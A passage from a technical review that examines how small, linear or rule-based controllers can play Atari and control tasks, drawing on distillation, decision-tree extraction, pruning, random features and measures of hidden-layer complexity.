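| Enduro | 7 | 257 | 299 | 302 | 2,368 |
| Fishing Derby | −10 | −59 | −29 | −1 | 87 |
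| Frostbite | 300 | 3,390 | 4,534 | 328 | 541,281 |
| Gravitar | 1,100 | 1,232 | 1,710 | 307 | 19,214 |
| Kangaroo | 1,200 | 3,800 | 9,493 | 6,740 | 24,034 |
| Name This Game | 920 | 5,884 | 7,787 | 7,257 | 54,387 |
| Qbert | 1,250 | 6,947 | 14,449 | 10,596 | 580,329 |
| Seaquest | 320 | 1,664 | 2,278 | 5,286 | 999,998 |
| Space Invaders | 830 | 723 | 890 | 1,976 | 48,681 |
| Star Gunner | 1,200 | 1,228 | 1,652 | 57,997 | 839,574 |
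| Time Pilot | 4,600 | 3,933 | 5,430 | 5,947 | 405,425 |

These 13 games favor DQN, which beat the Blob-PROST average in 10 of them. In other games, Blob-PROST did better in Pong (20.1 against 18.9), Ice Hockey (14.5 against −1.6) and Montezuma's Revenge (778 against 0), while DQN was far ahead in Breakout (401 against 47).

Liang and colleagues suggest that DQN does well in shooting games because it can predict where objects are going. They suggest it does well in games like Breakout and Space Invaders because these require a view of the whole screen, which pairs of objects can't capture. DQN's training also treated every lost life as the end of the game, which they suggest may explain some of its weaker results in games where dying is easy.

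Blob-PROST beats the tiny controllers in 9 of the 13 games, but it trained on about ten times as many frames and played much longer games. The median human-normalised score over these 13 games is 10% for the tiny controllers, 38% for Blob-PROST and about 2,400% for Agent57. Today's best agents are at least as good as Agent57, so Blob-PROST trails them by at least this much.

Part of the gap comes from Agent57's longer training, which lasted about 90 billion frames. But in Bowling, after 200 million frames each, the deep agent MEME (2022) scored 262 and Blob-PROST scored 59. Nobody has shown that a linear learner on Blob-PROST features would approach the deep agents' scores with more play. More play might not help, since Blob-PROST's scores sometimes collapsed late in training, as in Up 'n Down.

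### A linear controller with nonlinear features

At roughly DQN's level of play, Blob-PROST supports claim (a), that the decision is nearly linear given good features. It is much weaker evidence for claim (b), that the features are shallow functions of the image, because the learner is linear in features that are themselves nonlinear functions of the pixels.

The earlier example of a cannon that should fire only when lined up with an alien shows the difference. No weighted sum of the position digits gives that rule, but Blob-PROST has a feature for "alien directly above cannon". If a₁ and a₂ indicate the alien's column and c₁ and c₂ the cannon's, the feature is

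s = max(a₁c₁, a₂c₂)

The controller now fires if s − ½ is positive. This rule needs one weight and one constant because the feature has already compared the two positions. The same feature works on a screen with 40 columns, where a controller with one digit per pair of positions would have to learn 40 separate weights.

A ReLU network could also compute this feature. For values of 0 or 1, the product ac equals ReLU(a + c − 1), and the maximum of x₁ and x₂ equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). This takes two hidden layers between the blob positions and the controller. Researchers set these layers by hand instead of training them, but the agent still computes them at every step. Liang and colleagues similarly liken pairs of colours to a second convolutional layer and the maximum over positions to DQN's dense layers.

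Finding the blobs takes further work, because a program has to follow each region from pixel to neighbouring pixel to see where it ends, rather than compare the image with a stored template. So the agent's controller can be linear partly because its encoder is fairly elaborate. Moving the boundary between encoder and controller can make either look simple without changing what the agent computes.

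Blob-PROST also fits claim (c), since the agent compares two screens and never searches through possible futures. But Liang and colleagues didn't look inside a trained DQN, so we don't know whether its hidden layers compute anything like these offsets.

### Features learned without reward

A designer who knows Atari games may build useful knowledge into the features. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained an encoder without access to the reward. They tested it on CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, with a new random track for each attempt. The agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake, and earns points for covering the track. It solves the game if it averages 900 points over 100 attempts.

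The agent has three parts:

1. An autoencoder with 4,348,547 weights compresses each frame into 32 numbers, the image code z.
2. A recurrent network with 422,368 weights receives the image code and the last action and learns to predict the next image code. Its internal state h summarises what has happened so far.
3. A linear controller computes the action as W[z h] + b.

The first two parts learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. An evolutionary method similar to XNES then trained the controller to increase the score. The controller has 867 weights, about 0.02% of the total. Three of these are constants, one for each action, which leaves 288 weights per action. The other inputs account for 32 of those, so h must contain 256 numbers.

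With both z and h, the agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, with a standard deviation of 21. With z alone, the controller had 99 weights, and the agent averaged 632 ± 251, wobbling and missing sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer to the z-only controller raised the average to 788 ± 141.

A linear controller was therefore not enough for the image code z. Adding a hidden layer recovered more than half of the lost points, even though it gave the controller no information about earlier frames. Either the right decision was not linear in the code's 32 numbers, or the extra layer made a better policy easier to find. A weighted sum was enough once the controller also received h, because the recurrent network had already done work that a linear controller couldn't do with z.

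The random noise that this type of autoencoder adds to its code may have lowered the score with z alone. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) reports better driving after removing the noise, in an experiment that also left out the recurrent network. But its controller had a hidden layer of 10 units, so the experiment doesn't show how well a linear controller would have done.

The state h could help because it contains a prediction or simply because it remembers earlier frames, which show how fast the car is going. Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, provide evidence for memory. They used a convolutional network with random, untrained weights to turn each frame into 512 numbers v. These numbers feed a reservoir, a recurrent network that also keeps its random weights:

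xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + α f(W_in vₜ + W xₜ)

Here x contains another 512 numbers, α sets how quickly old information fades, and f is a simple function such as tanh. An evolutionary algorithm trained only a linear controller on v, x and a constant, with 3 × 1,025 = 3,075 weights for the three actions. The controller's average score was above 900 on 100 random tracks. The same untrained encoder also worked in a first-person game about dodging fireballs.

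This encoder had not been trained to recognise a road or predict the next frame. CarRacing apparently requires only sufficiently varied nonlinear features, some memory and a linear controller. But random features don't always work. Chang and Futagami mention an earlier agent with a random encoder and a random recurrent network that stayed below 200 points in the same game.

These results support claim (a) for CarRacing, but only with features that depend on earlier frames. They also fit claim (c). Ha and Schmidhuber note that their agent doesn't simulate possible futures before each action, though its recurrent network carries information about what is likely to happen next.

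### Features learned together with the controller

In an ordinary deep agent, the encoder and controller train together, so the encoder can learn features that suit the controller. In *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srouji, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2018) tested how small a controller can be and still work in this setting. They kept the convolutional layers of a standard Atari agent and replaced its dense layer of 512 units with two small modules, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 8 units. The sum of the modules' outputs determines the action.

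If the convolutional layers output 3,136 numbers, as in the Nature CNN, and the game has 18 actions, the new controller has 81,706 weights. The usual dense and output layers have 1,615,378, about 20 times as many. The experiment therefore directly tests whether a network needs the dense layer's weights.

Srouji and colleagues trained both versions three times on each of 60 Atari games. They counted 34 games as wins for the small controller by average reward during training and 35 by final reward, but these totals include an unknown number of games with similar results, which they credited to the small controller because it is smaller. The large layer was better in the other 26 and 25 games, respectively. Each run lasted 40 million frames, a fifth of DQN's training, so the large layer might also have gained an advantage with longer training.

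Still, the small controller performed well in many games, which suggests that most of the weights in the big dense layer are unnecessary in those games, at least early in training. This supports a version of claim (a) in which the features are the output of trained convolutional layers. It is little evidence for or against claim (b), because three trained layers come before the controller and do most of the network's arithmetic. Training can also shift more of the decision-making into those layers when the controller is smaller.

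The Atari comparison has no purely linear controller, so it doesn't show that the linear module could work alone. Srouji and colleagues tested the modules separately on simulated robots. A linear policy trained alone did reasonably well on some tasks. But when they removed the linear module from a trained pair, the remaining nonlinear module scored only 8 or 9% as much as an identical module trained alone. The two modules had learned to depend on each other, so a module's size is a poor guide to how much it contributes to the decision.

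### Random features against learned ones

If image recognition were nearly the whole problem, training a hidden layer should add little when the objects are already labelled. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davelouis, Martin and Bowling, 2025) comes close to testing this. It uses MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games in which each type of object has its own grid of ones and zeros. In Breakout, for example, separate grids show the paddle, the ball, the ball's previous position and the bricks.

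Their agents had one hidden layer of 1,600 ReLU units in Breakout and 1,800 in Space Invaders. In one condition, the hidden layer kept its random starting weights, so training changed only a linear controller on top of random features. In the other, training changed both layers. When every input was connected to every hidden unit, training the hidden layer raised the average score from about 5.5 to 11 in Breakout and from about 15 to 50 in Space Invaders.

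The agents didn't have to recognise anything in either condition, so the improvement must come from better use of the object positions. This counts against the idea that only recognition is hard. But a single hidden layer was enough for the improvement, and that layer may have learned relations as simple as "the ball is to the left of the paddle", which Blob-PROST already provides. More random units or longer training might also have narrowed the gap.

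The benefit of training the weights also depended on which inputs each hidden unit received. Davelouis and colleagues tested hidden units that each received only 9% of the inputs. In Space Invaders, units connected to neighbouring positions gave the best results with random weights but the worst with trained weights, because training barely improved them. Testing only one set of random features can therefore give a misleading estimate of how well a linear controller could perform.

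Agents can also learn to play Atari games from the full screen through random convolutional layers. In Norton's (2026) *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, a random encoder feeds four trained hidden layers of 64 units each, so the controller is far from linear. All five Pong agents from his earlier experiments finished between +16 and +20. When the emulator did not repeat actions at random, three Breakout agents scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 with a trained encoder. But the Pong agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero.

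Part of this delay arose because most of a Pong screen is bright and never changes, which makes the random encoder's output nearly the same on every screen. When Norton subtracted the average screen first, agents with random encoders learned Pong about as fast as agents with trained encoders did on ordinary screens. In Breakout, even with the same change, the average training score of agents with random encoders stayed 200 to 232 points below that of agents with trained encoders over runs of 50 million steps. Learned filters thus seem to matter much more in Breakout than in Pong, at least for the speed of learning.

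One of the Pong agents finished with a score of +18.8 even though only 3 of the 64 units in its first trained layer were still active, so nearly all the information it used from the screen had to pass through three numbers. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents with trained encoders kept almost all 64 units active in Pong, and it uses the number of active units as a measure of a game's complexity.

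Norton has since withdrawn that interpretation of his results. When the average screen was subtracted from the input, agents with random encoders ended with 59 to 63 active units in Pong instead of 3 to 6, with the same game and encoders. The count therefore depends heavily on how the inputs are scaled and centred. A narrow layer can be enough for Pong, and a layer with 60 active units isn't necessarily computing anything more complicated.

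## Shrinking trained networks by pruning, distillation and conversion to simple rules

The small controllers described so far learned their games from scratch. Researchers can also start with a large trained network and try to compress it into a smaller policy that plays as well, using pruning, distillation or conversion into if-then rules.

### Copying a policy into a smaller network

Rusu and colleagues distilled Atari agents in 2015 with a method that has three steps:

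1. A trained DQN, the teacher, plays a game. It picks a random action 5% of the time, which brings it into more varied situations.
2. A buffer stores the screens at each step along with the teacher's value for every action.
3. A new network, the student, trains on the buffer to match the teacher's outputs. The student doesn't play during training and never receives a reward.

Each student trained on 500 hours of play, less than half as much as its teacher had needed.

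The student can match the teacher's values directly or match only the teacher's best action. The method that worked best divides the values by 0.01, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and trains the student to match those probabilities.

Dividing by such a small number exaggerates the differences between actions. Actions with values of 1.00 and 1.02 get probabilities of 12% and 88%, while values of 1.00 and 1.20 give almost 0% and 100%. In Breakout, a student as large as its teacher reached 34% of the teacher's score by copying the values, 78% by copying the best action and 95% by copying these probabilities. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best action's value is often only slightly higher than the others, and this difference matters little when the student is trained to match the values themselves.

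A student trained to copy the teacher's action probabilities also has an easier task than the teacher had. Adding 5 to every action's value in a given situation would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the student doesn't have to estimate how much reward to expect. A DQN does, and may use part of its capacity for it.

Rusu and colleagues then made the students smaller. The averages below are geometric means over ten games.

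| Network | Filters in the three convolutions | Dense units | Weights | Share of teacher's weights | Average score, relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 32, 64, 64 | 512 | 1,693,362 | 100% | 100% |
| Large student | 16, 32, 32 | 256 | 427,874 | 25% | 108% |
| Medium student | 16, 16, 16 | 128 | 113,346 | 6.7% | 102% |
| Small student | 16, 16, 16 | 64 | 61,954 | 3.7% | 84% |

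The averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | Teacher's score | Large student | Medium student | Small student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 8,672 | 87% | 85% | 75% |
| Breakout | 304 | 106% | 98% | 79% |
| Enduro | 476 | 143% | 141% | 117% |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 104% | 104% | 104% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 764 | 102% | 86% | 96% |
| Pong | 16.2 | 101% | 104% | 97% |
| Qbert | 4,590 | 130% | 131% | 108% |
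| River Raid | 4,065 | 109% | 103% | 84% |
| Seaquest | 2,793 | 143% | 164% | 137% |
| Space Invaders | 1,450 | 79% | 49% | 21% |

Each test began from one of 100 positions that human experts had reached, so memorised button presses can't explain these scores. A network with 4 to 7% of DQN's weights can therefore play about as well as DQN did in most of these games. In *Real-time Policy Distillation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and Fazli (2019) trained the teacher and student at the same time, and report that students with as little as 1.7% of the teacher's weights matched it in most games.

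Comparing a small student only with its teacher can hide what the student loses by being small. In Qbert, the small student beat its teacher by 8%, but a full-size student beat it by 55%. The loss may also depend on how good the policy is. According to Rusu and colleagues, DQN played above human level in Breakout and Space Invaders and below it in Qbert and Ms. Pac-Man. The small student lost more than a fifth of the score in each of the first two games and almost nothing in the other two. Strong policies may therefore need more weights than weak ones, but four games are too few to establish a pattern.

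Most of the reduction in weights came from the big dense layer, which shrank from 1,606,144 weights to 50,240 in the small student. This fits the finding of Srouji and colleagues that a much smaller controller often does as well. The small student has 3.7% of the teacher's weights but does about 23% as many multiplications, mostly in the convolutions. Every student kept all five layers, so the experiment shows that the layers can be much narrower but provides no evidence for claim (b), that shallow features are enough.

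### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball's height is above 40. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which specifies an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, converted a DQN that plays Pong into a tree of this kind. They wanted a policy whose behaviour they could check mathematically. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

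1. The teacher plays ten games, and VIPER records each situation with the teacher's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the records, favouring situations in which the choice of action matters.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
4. The new tree plays ten games. VIPER records the situations that the tree reaches, together with the action that the teacher would have taken in each.
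5. VIPER repeats steps 2 to 4, up to a total of 80 rounds, and keeps the tree that performed best.

Step 4 is necessary because a mistake can take the tree into situations that the teacher never enters, where the teacher's own games contain no guidance. In step 2, the chance of drawing a situation s is proportional to

w(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

where Q is the teacher's action value. If the ball is moving away and the three actions are worth 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to arrive and the worst action would lose the point, the values might be 0.90, 0.20 and −0.10. The weight is then 1, so VIPER draws this situation 100 times as often.

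In Pong, the teacher receives images, but the tree receives the ball's position and velocity and its own paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Bastani and colleagues call this a seven-dimensional input, although they list eight numbers. The input doesn't include the opponent's paddle.

With these inputs, a tree of 769 nodes scored a perfect 21, the same as the DQN. Trees that scored lower could be much smaller. The table compares VIPER with DAGGER, an older method that gives every situation equal weight.

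| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 questions and 385 leaves. Since Bastani and colleagues limited the depth to 16, each decision takes at most 16 questions. Raising the score from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes.

Part of the node count comes from the form of a tree rather than the difficulty of Pong. Each question compares one quantity with a fixed threshold, so no single question can test whether the ball is higher than the paddle. If both can be at any of 100 heights and the rule is to move up exactly when the ball is higher, the tree needs at least 199 leaves, or 397 nodes. The two are level in 100 situations and the ball is one step higher in 99, and no two of these 199 situations can share a leaf. Each leaf covers a range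 of ball heights and a range of paddle heights, so a leaf containing two of the 199 situations would include situations that require different actions. A weighted sum represents the same rule with two weights, +1 for the ball's height and −1 for the paddle's.

The number 769 is also not a minimum. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees can be larger than their performance requires. VIPER's trees varied widely in size across other tasks. In cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, a three-node tree achieved a perfect score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

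The Pong tree shows that a few hundred thresholds are enough to win every point if the input already gives the positions and motion of the ball and paddle. It is weaker evidence that a person can understand the policy. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace which rules led to an action, but nobody can work through a deep tree in their head.

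### Simple rules on the network's own features

Two methods from 2026 apply simple rules to Atari agents without a list of object positions. They predict the agent's action from 16 features taken from a convolutional encoder like that of the Nature CNN. Both use SHAP, which measures a feature's contribution to an output by averaging how much the output changes when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose an output is 0 with no features, 1 with only A, 0 with only B and 3 with both. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its contribution is 2. B adds 0 or 2, so its contribution is 1.

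*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a method Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025 for simple tasks with two actions. The extended method groups an agent's recorded situations by their SHAP contributions, with one group per action. For each pair of groups, it finds a situation about equally far from both centres and looks up the agent's action there. One example per pair gives 36 examples for the 9 actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. The method then fits a simple surrogate policy to these examples.

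Qian and Zhao report that several decision trees scored about as well as the agents, even with so few examples. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tree slightly outscored an agent trained with PPO, a method that adjusts action probabilities directly, while weighted sums did noticeably worse. In Road Runner, trees slightly outscored the DQN and A2C agents, but all the surrogates of the PPO agent scored lower than the agent itself.

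In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped the selection step and fitted the surrogates to every recorded situation, using SHAP only to explain the result. The table shows each surrogate's score as a percentage of the agent's. Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, has eight physical quantities as inputs instead of image features.

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
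|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74% | 64% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87% | 42% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 103% | 107% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 99% | 91% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55% | 45% | −599% |

Logistic regression computes one weighted sum per action and picks the action with the largest, which is what claim (a) describes when it says the decision is nearly linear given good features. It kept 74 to 107% of the score in the two Atari games. The failure of linear regression doesn't count against the claim, because linear regression here predicts the action's number and rounds it. If the evidence is split between actions 2 and 8, it may predict 5, which could be an unrelated move.

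However, claim (a) may be true of these agents because of their architecture, as it is of the Nature CNN. If their output layer works directly on the 16 features, logistic regression did worse in Ms. Pac-Man because of how it was fitted. The difficult part would then be computing the 16 features from the image, and the surrogates use the original encoder for that.

The original agents' policies also seem to have been rather simple. In both Atari games, the A2C agent repeated a single action, so Qian and colleagues treat its results as uninformative. In its recorded play of Ms. Pac-Man, the PPO agent used only four of the nine actions. A surrogate that keeps 100% of such an agent's score may therefore have reproduced only a simple policy.

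The rules are also hard to interpret. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Nobody knows what these features represent on the screen. The printed trees stop after three conditions for readability, but the trees that produced the scores are larger.

### Deleting weights and training again

Pruning works on the weights directly. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used iterative magnitude pruning:

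1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network and keep the version that scored best.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero, counting all layers together.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 0.8ᵏ of the original weights after k rounds, which is about 11% after 10 rounds and 1.2% after 20. Sometimes the sparse network learns as well as the full one, while a network with the same number of randomly chosen connections does not. According to the "lottery ticket hypothesis", this happens because a large network contains small ones that happened to start with favourable weights.

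A sparse network could do well because of which connections survived pruning (the mask) or because of their starting weights. Vischer and colleagues compared four conditions to separate these explanations.

| Condition | Surviving connections | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mask/weights | Chosen by pruning | Original |
| Mask/permuted | Chosen by pruning | Original, shuffled within each layer |
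| Permuted/permuted | Shuffled within each layer | Original, shuffled within each layer |
| Random/re-init | Random across the whole network | New random values |

The first two conditions differ only in which connection gets which starting weight. Comparing mask/permuted with permuted/permuted shows whether it matters which connections each layer keeps, and comparing permuted/permuted with random/re-init shows the effect of how many it keeps.

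In dense networks, shuffling the starting weights usually made little difference, but shuffling the mask as well made the agents fail at much lower levels of pruning. Most of the effect therefore came from the mask. The starting weights mattered more in convolutional networks, including those that played Atari games. The Atari agents trained for only 2.5 million frames per round, about 1% of DQN's training, so they may not represent well-trained agents.

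The mask shows which inputs a network can do without. Vischer and colleagues looked at dense networks in MinAtar, whose inputs are grids of object positions. In Space Invaders, pruning removed the inputs for enemy bullets more than one step away from the agent. In Breakout, it removed the bottom row of the ball's grid, since the game is over when the ball gets there. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it removed most of the inputs for the slowest cars, keeping only those needed to react in time.

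In a maze game with 1,200 inputs, the pruned inputs for enemies all represented places that enemies can't reach. A new, fully connected network that received only the remaining inputs learned as quickly as one with all 1,200, so the pruned inputs were unnecessary. In cart-pole, the pole's angle and its rate of change were enough.

The Space Invaders result supports the idea that a simple policy can play reasonably well, since dodging a bullet at the last moment doesn't require long-range prediction. It doesn't show that an unpruned agent ignores distant bullets, because each round of this method trains a new network from the starting weights, and the final network is therefore not the original with parts removed. Performance in MinAtar's Space Invaders and Breakout also kept falling as pruning continued, whereas Freeway agents did well even with few weights left.

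Small weights can be important. A common way of choosing starting weights gives smaller values to layers with many inputs, so pruning the smallest weights removes more from those layers regardless of the task. Vischer and colleagues found that the choice of starting weights affected which inputs pruning removed.

### The size needed to play and the size needed to learn

Distillation trains a small network to copy a trained network's outputs, while reinforcement learning requires it to find good actions by trial and error, so we should distinguish the network size needed to represent a policy from the size needed to learn it. The first is the size of the smallest network that can reach a given score with some setting of its weights. The second is the size of the smallest network in which a particular training method reliably finds such a setting. The second can't be smaller than the first,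 but it can be much larger.

The size of a successful student network is an upper limit on the size needed to represent the policy. If a small network fails to learn from reward, this shows only that learning requires a larger network, at least with the training method used.

In experiments by Rusu and colleagues, a single network learned to play several games better by imitating trained teachers than by learning from reward. Their ten-game network had shared lower layers and a small controller for each game. It had 6.8 million weights, about 40% as many as ten separate DQNs. By imitating ten teachers, it reached 89% of their scores on average. Preliminary runs that trained a DQN on ten games from reward did no better than chance in most of them. With three games and the same architecture for both methods, the network trained by imitation reached 117% of the teachers' scores, and the one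 trained from reward reached 83.5%.

One reason they suggest is that extra weights make it easier to avoid poor solutions where training gets stuck. Another is that a DQN has to represent a sequence of policies as it improves, while a student only has to represent the last one. They also speculate that a large network learns faster from a rare success, so it can repeat it sooner.

Vischer and colleagues found the same difference with pruning. They compared agents that learned from reward with agents that learned to imitate a trained expert, using cart-pole, Acrobot (a double pendulum task) and several simulated robot tasks. The imitators could lose more of their weights before their performance fell. Vischer and colleagues conclude that learning from reward takes more weights because the agent must explore, learn from data that changes as its policy changes and work out which actions earned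 the reward. Their experiments don't separate the effects of these factors.

In the smaller tasks, however, agents pruned from large networks did no better than agents pruned from small ones when both had the same number of weights left.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, provide more direct evidence that exploration is part of the problem. They trained simulated robots with a method that uses an actor, which is the policy, and critics, which estimate how much reward the actor's actions will bring. Only the actor is needed after training. They left the critics unchanged and cut the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 128, 32 or 8, which left 32%, 5% or 1% of its weights. Scores fell in every task they tested.

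They then trained actors on experience collected by actors of a different size. A full-size actor that learned from a small actor's experience also did poorly, and the smaller the actor that had collected the data, the worse it did. When the smallest actor learned from a full-size actor's experience, its score generally improved in the tasks where shrinking had hurt most, so it could represent a better policy than the one it had learned from its own experience. In versions of the tasks with images as input, exchanging the data had no pronounced effect.

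The original training method uses the lower of two critics' estimates because critics often overestimate. With small actors, these estimates were too low and the actors varied their actions less. Using the average or the higher estimate raised the small actors' scores considerably. In one hopping-robot task, small actors sometimes beat the full-size actor trained with the original method. For the same task, the actor size needed to learn a policy therefore depends on the training method.

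Mastikhina and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, units that output zero for every situation in a test set. Sokar and colleagues drew attention to them in 2023, and researchers associate them with a network losing its ability to keep learning. Critics tended to have more dormant neurons when the actor was smaller, even though the critics stayed the same size.

Deleting a dormant unit leaves the network's outputs unchanged in all the tested situations, so a large network can be effectively smaller than its weight count. But a unit that is inactive throughout the test set may still become active in a new situation. Dormancy can also come from a training problem rather than an easy task, as it did in Norton's Pong agents with uncentred inputs.

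### Equal scores from different functions

A compressed policy can score as well as the original without making the same choices. Let V(s) be the reward that the teacher can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) the reward it can expect if it first takes action a. Bastani and colleagues use the identity

teacher's score − student's score = expected sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the student's game

where a is the student's action at each step. If several actions are equally good, the student can choose a different one from the teacher every time and lose nothing.

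Conversely, a student can copy almost all of the teacher's choices and still fail. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor in which the teacher walks left and then steps down to collect a prize worth T. A policy that always walks left differs from the teacher in only one place but earns nothing. One that always walks right collects a prize worth slightly less than T at the other end, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

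A surrogate can usually choose the same action as the agent and still score poorly, or agree less often and outscore it. In Road Runner, Qian and Zhao's tree agreed with the DQN agent on only 54.7% of actions but outscored it. In Ms. Pac-Man, logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent on 82.9% of actions but scored poorly. In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues' logistic regression agreed with the DQN agent in 73% of situations but scored nearly twice as much, so it describes the agent's computation poorly. The tree agreed in 78% of situations and scored less than half as much as the agent.

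Higher agreement would give better evidence, but only about the situations tested. Even a perfect match on every possible screen wouldn't show how the teacher computes its outputs, as the two skull-drawing networks illustrate. Compression therefore can't establish claim (c) about the original network.

Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes from a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent. The tree and the network both got perfect scores in their test games. But when the researchers used a program to check the tree from every starting position they considered safe, they found one near the edge of the screen from which its paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network didn't make this mistake. After adding one rule to the tree, they used the program to prove that it never loses. They couldn't check the network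 in the same way, so it may have other failures that the tree doesn't share.

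## Measuring and probing hidden layers

Researchers can leave a trained network as it is, rather than compress it, and study the numbers its hidden layers produce. They can measure how complicated these numbers are, or probe them for facts about the game.

### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network is linear across any region of inputs where none of its units switches on or off. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) identifies each linear region by its activation pattern, a list with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one.

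They counted how many regions a policy passes through as it acts. They connected successive states with straight lines and found every point where a unit switches, working through the network one layer at a time. The density of regions along a path is then

ρ = R / (N · L)

where R is the number of crossings, N the number of units and L the length of the path.

Suppose a network has one input x and two units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and a trajectory visits the states 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5. The first unit switches on at 1, and the second switches on at 2 and off again on the way back. That makes three crossings on a path of length 3.5, so the density is 3 / (2 × 3.5), or about 0.43.

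Cohan and colleagues applied this to continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the torque at a joint. They used PPO to train policies with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers on four simulated robots. Along a path recorded from the finished policy, the number of crossings grew by only about 50% during training. If good control required many small linear pieces, training should have packed regions densely along the paths that the policy uses. Paths produced by random actions had about the same density of regions as the recorded path. Density fell along the paths that the policy was taking at each stage of training, because those paths grew longer.

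Training therefore didn't divide the input into much finer regions than the random starting weights had. The policies could still be complex, because training can change what the network computes inside each region without adding regions. The count also treats all boundaries alike, however sharply the function bends there, so a zigzag and an almost straight line can have the same count.

The density also depended on how the network learned. Networks that Cohan and colleagues trained to imitate a PPO policy had far fewer crossings, and their density did not generally grow. This fits the earlier finding that imitation needs fewer weights than learning from reward, although Cohan and colleagues suggest that the choice of starting weights may also have contributed.

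None of these results come from Atari. The Nature CNN has 12,800 + 5,184 + 3,136 + 512 = 21,632 ReLU units, over 100 times as many as the largest of these policies, and its input is an image. We don't know whether its regions also grow by only 50%.

### How many directions the features use

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports Atari results for a different measure, applied to the last hidden layer of networks that estimate action values. The layer's outputs are put in a table Φ, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit. If one unit always outputs twice as much as another, the two columns contain only one independent direction.

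The singular values of the table, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how large the features are along each of d perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for nearly all of the total:

srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Kumar and colleagues set δ to 0.01, so the effective rank is the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of their total. If the singular values are 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two add up to 90% of the total and the first three to 99.5%. The effective rank is therefore 3, even though the features vary in four directions.

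In Atari experiments, a DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank of a 512-unit layer fell, often to between 20 and 100. It still fell with four times as much data.

Because of the output layer, a low rank is much weaker evidence that the network computes something simple than it first appears. For 18 actions, the output layer computes 18 weighted sums of the 512 features, so its output depends on at most 18 directions in feature space. If the earlier layers computed the 18 action values themselves, 18 units in the last hidden layer would be enough, however complicated the policy.

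The rank also doesn't depend on how hard the features were to compute. The earlier zigzag with 1,024 linear pieces is a single feature, so its rank is 1. A direction that the effective rank leaves out can still affect the output, because the output layer could give it a very large weight, as with the fourth direction in the example above.

A low rank can also mean that the network is damaged. If two situations call for different actions but produce the same features, no output layer can give the right action for both. Kumar and colleagues found that scores generally fell along with the rank. In a small grid world, where they could calculate the correct action values, they tested how well the best linear output layer could produce these values from the network's features. As the rank fell, the error grew, and by the end of training the features were useless for this purpose.

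"Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning" traced the collapse in the rank of a network's learned features to bootstrapping, in which a network trains on targets that include its own earlier estimates, as DQN does. The rank didn't collapse when a network trained on the same task to match the total reward that actually followed, so the low rank came from the training method and not from the task being easy.

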